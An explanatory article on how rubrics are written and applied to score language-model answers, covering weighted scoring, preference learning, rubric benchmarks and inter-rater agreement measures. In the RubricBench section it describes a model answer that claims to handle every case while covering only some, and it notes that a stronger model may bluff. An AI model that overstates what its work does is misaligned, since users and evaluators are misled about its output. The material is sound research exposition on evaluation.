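# Turning user intent into consistent rubrics for judging AI outputs

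## What a rubric is and how it produces a score

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays and science projects, and developers of language models now use them to score the models' answers. Rubrics are most useful where no answer key exists. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it can't check whether a travel plan or a reply to a worried patient is good. Someone has to decide what "good" means for each request, and a rubric records that decision so that other people or models can apply it.

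*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets out four requirements for a rubric. Its criteria should be in plain language, it should state how they relate to one another, each should stand on its own, and a second evaluator should be able to check each one and get the same result. The requirement that each criterion stand on its own is partly an aspiration, since the survey also notes that criteria in real rubrics often depend on one another.

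### A walking tour of Lisbon

Suppose a user asks a chatbot: "Plan a one-day walking tour of Lisbon for my elderly parents." A rubric for this request might have four criteria, each with a weight for how much it matters. Here it is, applied to two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids steep climbs | 1.0 | met | met |
| Includes a rest stop every hour | 0.7 | met | not met |
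| Gives opening hours | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Names no place that does not exist | 0.9 | met | met |
| Total | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The decision in each cell, met or not met, is a verdict. A person who gives verdicts is a rater. A language model that does the same job is a judge (some papers prefer "verifier", "grader" or "autorater"). The score is the sum of the weights of the met criteria divided by the sum of all the weights:

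score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is a criterion's weight and v is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Answer A gets 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 and Answer B gets 2.2/2.9 = 0.76. Dividing by the total keeps every score between 0 and 1, whether the rubric has four criteria or twenty.

The weights follow the scale in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gives 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to pitfalls, meaning common or dangerous errors that the answer earns credit for avoiding. Each answer in this example misses one of the four criteria, so with equal weights both would score 0.75. Answer A scores higher only because the rubric's writer thought that tired parents need a bench more than they need to know a museum's closing time.

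### From the classroom

The word "rubric" comes from the Latin *ruber*, red. Monks who copied books by hand opened each major section with a large red letter, and "rubric" came to mean the heading itself. James Popham, an education researcher at UCLA, tells this history in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), published by ASCD, an association for educators. He dates the modern sense to about the 1970s, when specialists who scored students' compositions began to use the word for their scoring rules. He thought "scoring guide" would have worked just as well, but that the specialists wanted a more obscure term.

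Popham's rubric has criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a scoring strategy. The strategy can be holistic, where the scorer weighs everything together and gives one overall mark, such as 7 out of 10 for the Lisbon tour. It can also be analytic, with a separate mark for each criterion, such as 4 out of 5 for the route and 2 out of 5 for the pacing. Chen and colleagues add a finer-grained option they call atomic, where every criterion is a yes-or-no question, as in the Lisbon table. Some education researchers would call that a checklist and keep the word "rubric" for tools that describe levels of quality, but AI researchers use the word more loosely.

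Yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up, and when two people disagree about a score, they can see which criterion they judged differently. But these criteria don't measure how close an output came to passing. A tour with a café stop every seventy minutes fails the rest-stop criterion just as a tour with no stops does.

Popham would have had a different objection to the Lisbon rubric, which is that its criteria fit only one task. He thought such criteria essentially worthless for teaching, because a student who masters them has learned little that carries over to the next assignment. He granted that they make scoring faster and make scorers much more likely to agree, so they suit someone who just wants to score this answer. They are less suitable when the scores are used to train a model, because the model is then in the student's position. Popham's complaint about teachers who drill for the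 test and neglect the skill applies to that training too.

### Learning from comparisons

Before language-model developers adopted rubrics, they mainly put human judgment into training by asking people which of two outputs they preferred, without specifying criteria. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same request and a label for the one a person preferred.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that human comparisons could be used to train behaviour that nobody knew how to specify with a formula. They showed contractors pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which clip was better. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. The researchers used these answers to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how good a behaviour is. At the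 same time, they trained a policy, the model that chooses the actions, to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

A comparison yields no number, so the method needs a way to get from "A is better" to a reward. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players:

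P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r(A) is the reward model's number for answer A. If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. To fit the reward model, researchers adjust it until it gives high probability to the choices people made. The usual penalty for one pair is −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(other)). This is 0.13 when the model scores the preferred answer 2 higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores it 2 lower, so the pairs it gets badly wrong affect the fit most.

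The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. A rubric score of 0.90, by contrast, means that the answer met criteria worth nine-tenths of the total weight. The two kinds of number are not interchangeable. If the Lisbon scores are used as rewards, the formula gives Answer A only a 53% chance of being preferred. Even a perfect answer would have only a 73% chance against a worthless one, because two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Rubric scores therefore have to be stretched to a wider scale before they are used to predict people's choices.

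*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to text. The researchers collected almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In 61% of cases, people preferred its summaries to the ones the posters had written. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

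Two years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same steps to build InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models trained to do what users ask. They wanted a model that acts on the user's intention, which includes both what the instruction spells out and what the user expects without saying it, such as telling the truth. The Lisbon request mentions elderly parents and a single day, but leaves unsaid that the plan should take hills into account and include only museums that exist. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their models picked up the preferences of their 40 or so contractors and of the researchers who instructed them.

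### Back to written criteria

No one can read a reward model to see what standard it applies. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) argues that the human labels used to train one are hard to interpret too, because even when a company publishes tens of thousands of them, no one can summarise what they mean as a whole. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, wrote roughly ten principles and had a language model use them to choose between pairs of answers to harmful requests. These choices replaced human labels for harmfulness, though people still labelled helpfulness. They then trained a reward model on both sets of labels in the usual way. This made the written standard readable to anyone, although the policy was still trained using a reward model that no one could read.

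The principles were also very broad. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that an instruction to pick the less harmful response gives the judge a lot of discretion over what counts as harmful. Vague instructions had also caused problems with their human raters. When ranking replies to users who talked about self-harm, some raters favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

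So Mu and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, broke their policy on unsafe requests into small yes-or-no propositions, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticises the user". A judge estimated the probability that each proposition was true of a given reply. The training reward was a weighted sum of those probabilities plus the score from an ordinary reward model. To set the weights, they generated sets of replies whose correct ranking they already knew from the policy, then fitted the weights to reproduce that ranking, whereas the weights in the Lisbon rubric were chosen by hand. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the resulting model scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a version that relied on human feedback.

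Those propositions covered broad types of request. Writing separate criteria for each request takes far more work. For HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for 5,000 health conversations, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of similar design, reports that the median HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria. A judge answers yes or no for each criterion, one at a time.

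Unlike the Lisbon rubric, HealthBench subtracts points for errors. Its criteria are worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones describe things a good answer would never do. A single conversation can therefore score below zero, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). The Lisbon formula cannot produce a negative score. An answer that invents a museum loses at most the 0.9 it would have earned for inventing nothing.

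Rubrics have since moved into commercial use. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers report using rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though the reports often give little detail. They also explain that a constitution sets out what matters before any request arrives, while a rubric sets out what matters for a particular request. "Avoids steep climbs" would be an absurd general principle for a chatbot, but it is the most important criterion for this tour.

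### Where the user's intent can get lost

It takes three steps to turn what the Lisbon user wants into a score of 0.90. Someone writes the criteria, someone judges the output against them, and a formula combines the verdicts. Part of the user's intent can be lost at each step.

No criterion in the Lisbon rubric requires the reply to contain a tour. "Sorry, I can't help with that" includes no uphill walks and names no imaginary places, so a literal-minded rater would have to give it 1.9 points out of 2.9, or 0.66. The person who wrote the rubric assumed there would be a tour, just as the user assumed the museums would be real.

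The verdicts are a separate source of error, because even a sensible criterion needs interpretation. A rater may have to decide what counts as steep, or whether half an hour on a tram is a rest stop. Shan and Shao observe that criteria typically define what to evaluate but not how. Raters fill that gap in different ways, even when they are experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses cases where doctors gave opposite verdicts on the same answer. A judge can also get a verdict wrong. When Mu and colleagues tested judge models of four sizes on propositions the researchers had labelled themselves, average accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest.

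The arithmetic can also mislead, even when every verdict is right. Suppose a tour has regular rests, correct opening hours and only real places, but its route goes straight up the stairways of the Alfama, one of Lisbon's old hill districts. It scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, the same as the refusal and only a tenth of a point below Answer B. The correct opening hours raise its score, but they would be little help to the parents on the stairs. *ClinConsensus* calls this type of scoring "compensatory", meaning that merits in one place make up for faults in another.

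## Writing criteria from what the user asked for

The refusal could score 0.66 because the Lisbon rubric covers only what its writer had to infer and omits the user's explicit request for a one-day walking tour of Lisbon. People easily make this mistake because stated requirements seem too obvious to write down. Language models tend to make the opposite mistake, listing the stated requirements but missing those the user took for granted.

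### From a request to a list of questions

Adding three separate criteria works better than adding one: the answer lays out a walking route, the route is in Lisbon, and it fits into a day. With a single fifth criterion, "Proposes a one-day walking tour of Lisbon", a two-day tour of Lisbon and a one-day tour of Porto would both fail, and we couldn't tell from the verdict which part went wrong. If each of the three has a weight of 1.0, the refusal's score drops to 1.9/5.9, or 0.32. The refusal still gets this credit because it contains no steep climbs or imaginary places. An answer with no route can't meet the first of those criteria if it is reworded as "Proposes a route without steep climbs", and the same change to the criterion about imaginary places brings the refusal's score down to zero.

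Unstated requirements take more judgment. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of judges that use rubrics, gives the example of explaining blockchain to one's grandparents, where jargon is wrong even if nobody forbids it. Its guide for annotators also mentions a walking tour for the elderly, which implies rest breaks and accessible routes. Chen and colleagues call such items implicit-expectation criteria. Each one is a guess about the user. The word "elderly" in the Lisbon request supports the rest stops, though the parents may not need them. The criterion about opening hours is based on what tourists generally want rather than on anything in the request, which is a good reason to give it less weight.

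*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates rubrics automatically, requires each criterion to be worded so that it has a clear pass condition, tests only one thing, makes sense without outside material, and does not depend on any other criterion. Its judge sees the answer and a single criterion but not the user's request, so "Avoids steep climbs" would work but "Suits the user's parents" would not. A maximum gradient of 8% would be easier to check, but it would also fail a good tour with one short ramp up to a viewpoint.

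The last step is to try the draft on real answers. A criterion that every answer passes doesn't help separate them. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, treat such a criterion as too broad. They collect eight sample answers to each request, and when more than two pass a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. For example, "Is suitable for older visitors" might become separate questions about benches, toilets and shade.

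### Criteria drift

Reading real answers also changes what people want from them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they find out what their criteria are by grading. The researchers noticed this while testing EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria for a task and writes several candidate checks for each. The user edits the criteria and marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

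Nine practitioners who use language models in their products tried EvalGen on a task of extracting named entities from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants started with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing outputs where only some were, they wanted to require that *most* be proper nouns. Another said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" after noticing that some outputs kept a hashtag, as in #Nike, while others gave just the name, and wondering whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable without the symbol.

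The rule left the hashtag question open, which became clear from the outputs. Changing "all" to "most" looks more like lowering the standard to what the model could do. Changes like this make a rubric easier to pass without bringing it closer to what the user wanted.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have stopped the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, and new inputs or a new model will produce new outputs. They compare this to courts, where standards are never fully settled because new cases keep coming in. They may be right, but their evidence comes from nine people working on a task that the researchers supplied. Some participants may have changed their criteria simply because they were still working out what they were supposed to want.

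The two participants who graded outputs before choosing any criteria were glad they had, and another thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first. But someone who has seen the answers can write criteria that favour one of them, knowingly or not, which is why Zhang and colleagues kept answers away from their annotators. A rubric writer can get most of the benefits of both approaches by testing the draft on one set of answers and using the rubric to score another. Changing a criterion also means regrading the answers already marked under the old one. Otherwise people mark outputs bad only to be consistent with their earlier marks, as one EvalGen user did twice.

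*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool designed with criteria drift in mind. The user builds a rubric for a text, such as a marketing text, and a language model scores the text against it. The user can click on any score to see why the text got it, why it didn't get a higher one, and how to change the text to reach a chosen level. The tool gives the same three kinds of feedback on the rubric, which a model scores against a "rubric-of-rubrics", a list of criteria for good criteria. In experiments with 48 people revising texts and 36 people creating rubrics, those who used the tool produced better work and felt more in control than those who got a read-only rubric or ordinary written feedback. A language model judged the work, though the researchers checked its scores against human experts' scores. Only six people tried the full process of writing a rubric, using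 it on their own text and revising it, so there is little evidence yet on how well the tool handles drift.

Another option is to ask the user before any work begins. In *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2025), a "manager" model asks the person who wants the work a few questions, turns the replies into a weighted rubric, and hands it to a "worker" model. The user can then edit the criteria and weights directly. The manager's training includes a penalty for bothering the user:

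cost = log(1 + 0.1 × easy + 0.5 × medium + hard) / log(16)

where the three words stand for the number of questions at each level of difficulty. One hard question costs 0.25, three cost 0.5 and fifteen cost 1. Each further question therefore costs less than the one before, whereas most people find the tenth question more annoying than the first.

Masters and colleagues trained the manager on 175 professional tasks with expert-written rubrics and tested it on 44 others. The worker made eight attempts at each test task, and the manager picked the best, which was then scored with the expert's rubric. The average score was 0.58 when the manager picked without a rubric. It was 0.68 with rubrics from a manager trained to imitate example dialogues, 0.74 after further training by reinforcement learning, and 0.81 with the experts' own rubrics.

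It is less clear how much of that comes from the conversation. Each manager's rubric received a score for how well it ranked the eight attempts, where 1 is the expert's own ranking. An untrained manager that asked no questions scored 0.80. The manager trained by imitation, which did ask questions, scored 0.81, and reinforcement learning raised this to 0.87. Asking seems to have helped little until the manager had learned which questions to ask and how to use the answers. A language model played the person answering, with preferences taken from the expert's fixed rubric. Those preferences could not change in response to a draft, so the experiment does not test the problem that Shankar and colleagues found.

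### How much a human-written rubric adds

Most systems skip the conversation and have a model write the rubric from the request alone. RubricBench measures the downside of this approach with 1,147 preference pairs taken from existing collections. Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult pairs, and in many the worse answer looks better because it is at least one and a half times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.

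Two annotators independently drafted a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts into the final human-written rubric, keeping the items that both supported and removing anything subjective or inessential. Each final rubric had 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions, usually 4 to 6. The researchers also spot-checked rubrics for safety and reasoning tasks against separate model answers.

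Each judge then chose between the two answers under three conditions, with everything but the rubric held fixed. These are the results for six of the seven judges, as percentages of correct choices:

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Human-written rubric | Rubric gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
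| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

The last column is the rubric gap, the accuracy a judge gains when a human-written rubric replaces a model-written one. It is between 22 and 28 points for every judge, weak or strong. Random guessing would score 50%, and the two weakest judges scored below that without a rubric because of how the researchers chose the pairs. The gap would probably be smaller on everyday requests, where the better answer more often looks better too.

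The choice of rubric can reverse the verdict on an answer. In one example, a user asked for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, another kind of database, "to handle all the cases". No short program can do this. The human-written rubric required the answer to acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic, state which subset it supports, and implement that subset. The model-written rubric required the code to cover literally every case, using particular software libraries and a programming pattern that the user hadn't mentioned.

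Answer A was a partial converter that claimed to handle everything. Answer B explained why handling everything was infeasible and offered working code for a stated subset. By the human criteria, B is clearly better, since A neither admits the problem nor says what it leaves out. The judge using the model-written rubric accepted A and rejected B as incomplete, penalizing B for being honest about its limits.

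In a less clear case, another user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric calls for a clarifying question and rejects an answer that assumes 3% and calculates the savings. Many users would prefer the calculation as long as the assumption was clearly stated, so even an expert's rubric reflects someone's view of what the user wants.

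Zhang and colleagues also compared generated criteria with human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The best method starts from broad criteria that people have chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. The researchers call these hallucinations, which seems harsh. If a person writes 5 criteria and a model writes 15, 67% of the model's criteria will go unmatched even if it finds all 5. Ratings of individual criteria are better evidence. In those ratings, 18% of the model-written criteria fell in the lowest category for necessity, compared with 10% of the human ones. Models also wrote more criteria that were strict about something unimportant.

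Using more computing power to generate rubrics didn't improve accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8%, and rounds of self-revision left Gemini-3-Flash at about 58%. But Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% with eight. The generated rubrics lacked the few criteria that mattered, and asking the same model again didn't produce them.

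Even with human-written rubrics, judges' accuracy levels off near 85%. Some of the remaining pairs are probably too close to judge reliably, but judges also misapply good criteria. In one case, the rubric required complete, ready-to-use code. The judge noted that one answer lacked this but chose it anyway for its better explanation. On the database request, a judge with the correct rubric preferred code that compiled, even though it had only comments where the conversion code should have been.

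Later models have not closed the gap between their own rubrics and human ones. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on RubricBench, where it scored 61.1% with no rubric and 60.3% with a rubric it wrote itself. The much weaker GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with the human rubrics.

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes and Layne C., 2026) tests rubrics that newer models, including Anthropic's Opus-5, wrote for HealthBench conversations. The researchers altered answers to pass or fail either the model's rubric or the experts' rubric, then checked whether the score on the other changed too. Changes that lowered an answer's score on either rubric also lowered it on the other, but changes that raised it on one did not reliably raise it on the other. A model-written rubric may therefore be useful for detecting that a chatbot is getting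 worse but still be a poor target for improving it.

Generated rubrics do better in some narrow fields. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes a system that uses expert guidance to generate rubrics for financial research. On two of three benchmarks, its scores agreed with the experts' more closely than any rival method's did. On the third, a method that rewards long lists of facts did about as well, but the experts' rubrics there list many facts that the query doesn't request, so agreement with them is a less useful goal.

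### One rubric for everything, or one per request

A general rubric, with criteria such as clarity and accuracy that fit every request, omits what is specific to each request. But rubrics are hard to write, so reusing one saves work, and it makes scores on different requests easier to compare. It also suits Popham's view that criteria should carry over from one task to the next.

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical argument against fixed rubrics in *CARMO*, which presents a method where a model writes new criteria for each request. They prove that for any finite set of criteria, there is some "true reward", or standard for judging answers, that is uncorrelated with every one of them. No weighting of the criteria can then predict that reward better than guessing its average every time.

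A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a Lisbon rubric has two criteria about food, and the user wants the parents to have exactly one lunch:

| Includes a restaurant lunch | Tells them to bring a picnic | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no |

If the four kinds of tour are equally common, half the tours with a restaurant lunch are good, and so are half of those without one. The same is true of the picnic. Each criterion is about lunch, which is exactly what the user cares about, and each has zero correlation with what the user wants. A weighted sum is no better, because covariance adds up:

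Cov(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂, R) = w₁Cov(c₁, R) + w₂Cov(c₂, R) = 0

where c₁ and c₂ are the criteria, w₁ and w₂ their weights, and R the true reward.

The general proof treats each criterion as a list of numbers, one for every possible pair of request and answer, with the average subtracted. Two such lists are uncorrelated when they are at right angles. The weighted sums of n criteria fill at most n dimensions, but there are infinitely many possible requests and answers, so other directions remain. We can find one by taking any standard that the criteria can't reproduce exactly and subtracting the best prediction that a weighted sum of them can make. The remainder is at right angles to every criterion, so if it is the true reward, the rubric's scores are uncorrelated with it.

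This matters much less to someone writing a rubric for a narrow task. The proof fixes the criteria first and then constructs a reward they can't detect, whereas a person writing a rubric for Lisbon tours starts with what a user wants and then looks for criteria that fit. In the lunch example, adding "Includes exactly one lunch" is enough, because it matches the reward perfectly. With that third criterion, weighted sums can reproduce every possible standard for those four kinds of tour, so none is undetectable. The reward in the general proof may also be one that no user has ever held.

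The theorem also doesn't favour writing a new rubric for each request. Any fixed procedure that generates criteria and adds up the verdicts still gives each pair of request and answer a single score, and some reward is uncorrelated with those scores too. Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as insight into how fixed criteria fail and say it doesn't refute their use in practice. The practical case for tailoring criteria to the request has to come from experiments. Theirs showed a 2.1% gain on RewardBench, which tests how well judges pick the preferred answer.

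The two options can also be combined. Sun and colleagues infer one shared bank of criteria from preference pairs and select six for each request. This scored 82.8% on RubricBench, close to the 83.1% for rubrics that people wrote for each request, but on safety it scored 83.8% against 92.5% for the human rubrics. At least on this benchmark, people seem to check mostly for a fairly small set of concerns, and the hard part seems to be knowing which ones apply.

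Old rubrics are hard to reuse because similar requests can need different criteria. Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, imagine a user who wants a hotel for two nights for at most $300 in total, including taxes and mandatory fees. The most similar past request might be for a family hotel at up to $300 *per night*, but its rubric would set the wrong limit and not check for fees. A more useful criterion comes from a restaurant booking, where the total had to include an 18% service charge for large groups. Although the subjects differ, both requests require a price that includes everything the customer will have to pay.

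Deng and colleagues index old criteria by requirement and adapt them to new requests. This raised accuracy on part of RubricBench from 47.1% to 53.3%, which closed 22% of the gap to human-written rubrics. Simply showing a model the rubrics for similar requests didn't reliably help. In two of five settings, the resulting rubrics were no closer to the human ones than rubrics written from the request alone.

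### Generated rubrics that do harm, and how to repair them

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, even a model-written rubric was better than none, though the stronger judges gained only a few points. On other benchmarks it can be much worse. Shen and colleagues tested two judges on JudgeBench, which has pairs of answers to hard questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and on PPE, a large collection of human preferences. The figures are percentages of correct choices:

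| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Split, filtered and reweighted | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the request alone lowered both judges' accuracy by 10 to 16 points. On JudgeBench, accuracy fell well below 50%. Random noise would only pull it towards 50%, so unless ties counted as errors, the judges chose the worse answer more often than not when using these rubrics. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model that hasn't seen any answers writes criteria for good answers in general, such as clarity and completeness, while the judge needs to know what separates two answers that are both fairly clear and complete. Overlapping criteria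 make this worse. If "clear", "well organised" and "easy to follow" are three separate criteria, a tidy answer is credited three times for the same merit.

Writing the rubric after reading sample answers undid most of the damage, but in three of the four columns the rubric was still slightly worse than none. The full repair beat having no rubric in all four. Besides splitting broad criteria, it discards criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, removes near-duplicates, and weights overlapping criteria so that they aren't counted several times. Some of the gain on JudgeBench may come from solutions in the sample answers. Half of these answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than either judge, so a rubric written after reading them could contain the right answer to a mathematics problem.

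*Rubricon*, from October 2026, builds on this method. It has a model write five draft rubrics and compares them using answers from a stronger and a weaker model. The comparison relies on a number called the strong–weak edge:

edge = share of the stronger model's answers that pass − share of the weaker model's answers that pass

Rubricon collects five answers from the stronger model and three from the weaker one, and a judge checks each answer three times. Suppose "Avoids steep climbs" passes in 12 of 15 checks for the stronger model and 3 of 9 for the weaker. Its edge, the difference between the two pass rates, is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. If "Gives opening hours" passes in 6 of 15 and 6 of 9, perhaps because the weaker model makes them up, its edge is −0.27. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge. It then adds criteria in several steps and finally drops any that have an edge below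 −0.10 or that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy.

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the generated rubrics by ranking eight models' answers to each task twice, once with the generated rubric and once with an expert's. They then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Averaged over four benchmarks, the correlation was 0.359 for the first drafts, 0.408 for the finished rubrics, and 0.428 after a second round of additions and pruning. It was 0.393 for the method of Shen and colleagues.

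The step that checked the rubric against the request's explicit requirements added nothing on average. The biggest gain, from 0.362 to 0.388, came from having one model write deliberately bad answers, having another list their defects, and turning those defects into criteria. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models already cover what the request says but need a bad answer to identify what it leaves unsaid. It also refines their conclusion about computing power. Extra computation did help here, but the system used it to test criteria against answers instead of rewriting them from the request.

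The improvement is still modest, and a correlation of 0.428 is far from matching an expert's ranking. On RubricBench, Rubricon scored 59.8%, counting only pairs where its scores clearly differed, while an ordinary AI agent with no prescribed method for building rubrics scored 59.3%. Good judges score about 85% with human-written rubrics. When rubrics were used as a training reward for a small model, Rubricon's led to a final HealthBench score, based on the physicians' criteria, that was 4.5% higher than with rubrics from Shen and colleagues.

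The strong–weak edge is also limited because it treats the stronger model as right. "Admits that the request is impossible" is the most important criterion for the database request, but pruning would remove it if the stronger model were more likely to bluff.

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review and improve the generated rubrics, which they say still takes far less time than writing them from scratch. The choice of reviewers matters. For GAMUT, a test of whether answers include all the important facts, a model drafted the rubrics. According to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), a general pool of annotators could not improve on the drafts. A small in-house team took over, revised them in two rounds, and dropped a few questions for which no sound rubric seemed possible.

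## Measuring how consistently people apply a rubric

Even a carefully reviewed rubric gives unreliable scores if people read it differently. If one rater counts half an hour on a tram as a rest stop and another doesn't, Answer A's score for the Lisbon tour is either 0.90 or 0.66. Researchers measure how often this happens by having two or more people judge the same answers independently, then comparing their verdicts.

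### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which two raters match. It looks better than it should when most verdicts are the same. Suppose two raters each give 100 verdicts:

| | Rater 2: met | Rater 2: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: met | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| Rater 1: not met | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 73 + 13 = 86%. But two people who never read the answers, and simply said "met" 80% of the time at random, would both say "met" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both say "not met" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from that level towards perfect agreement:

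kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. If each rater had marked half the criteria as met, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. By a convention from the 1970s, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement and anything higher as "almost perfect", but these cut-offs have no mathematical basis.

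Correcting for chance agreement can change a comparison of how consistent raters are. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) had ten physicians mark five models' answers to 200 medical questions as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of verdicts about the weakest model and 82.9% about a larger model from the same family. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62 for the weakest model and 0.66 for the larger one, so the six-point lead disappeared. Only 14% of the weakest model's answers were correct, and two physicians who marked nearly every answer incorrect would agree most of the time by chance.

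Kappa is undefined when both annotators give every item the same verdict. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, two annotators checked whether 400 stored preferences were still valid, and both said yes every time. Observed and chance agreement are both 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero. It's therefore worth reporting raw agreement and the share of "met" verdicts alongside kappa.

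Kappa compares two raters who have judged the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, allows for items that some of them skipped, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For the 100 verdicts above, alpha is 1 − 0.14/0.32 = 0.56, the same as kappa. On a scale with more than two levels, the researcher also chooses how to measure the distance between ratings. Philipp and colleagues had the physicians rate each question as easy, medium or hard, coded these as 0, 1 and 2, and squared the differences, so that a disagreement between easy and hard counted four times as much as one between easy and medium. Alpha was 0.60 for whether an answer was correct and only 0.21 for how hard the question was.

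The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, such as a rubric's total. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, with the rest coming from the raters. Some versions count it as error when one rater marks everything lower than the others do, while others ignore this because the ranking stays the same. It also matters whether the figure describes one rater or the average of several. Averaging cancels out part of each rater's error, so if a single rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

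R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

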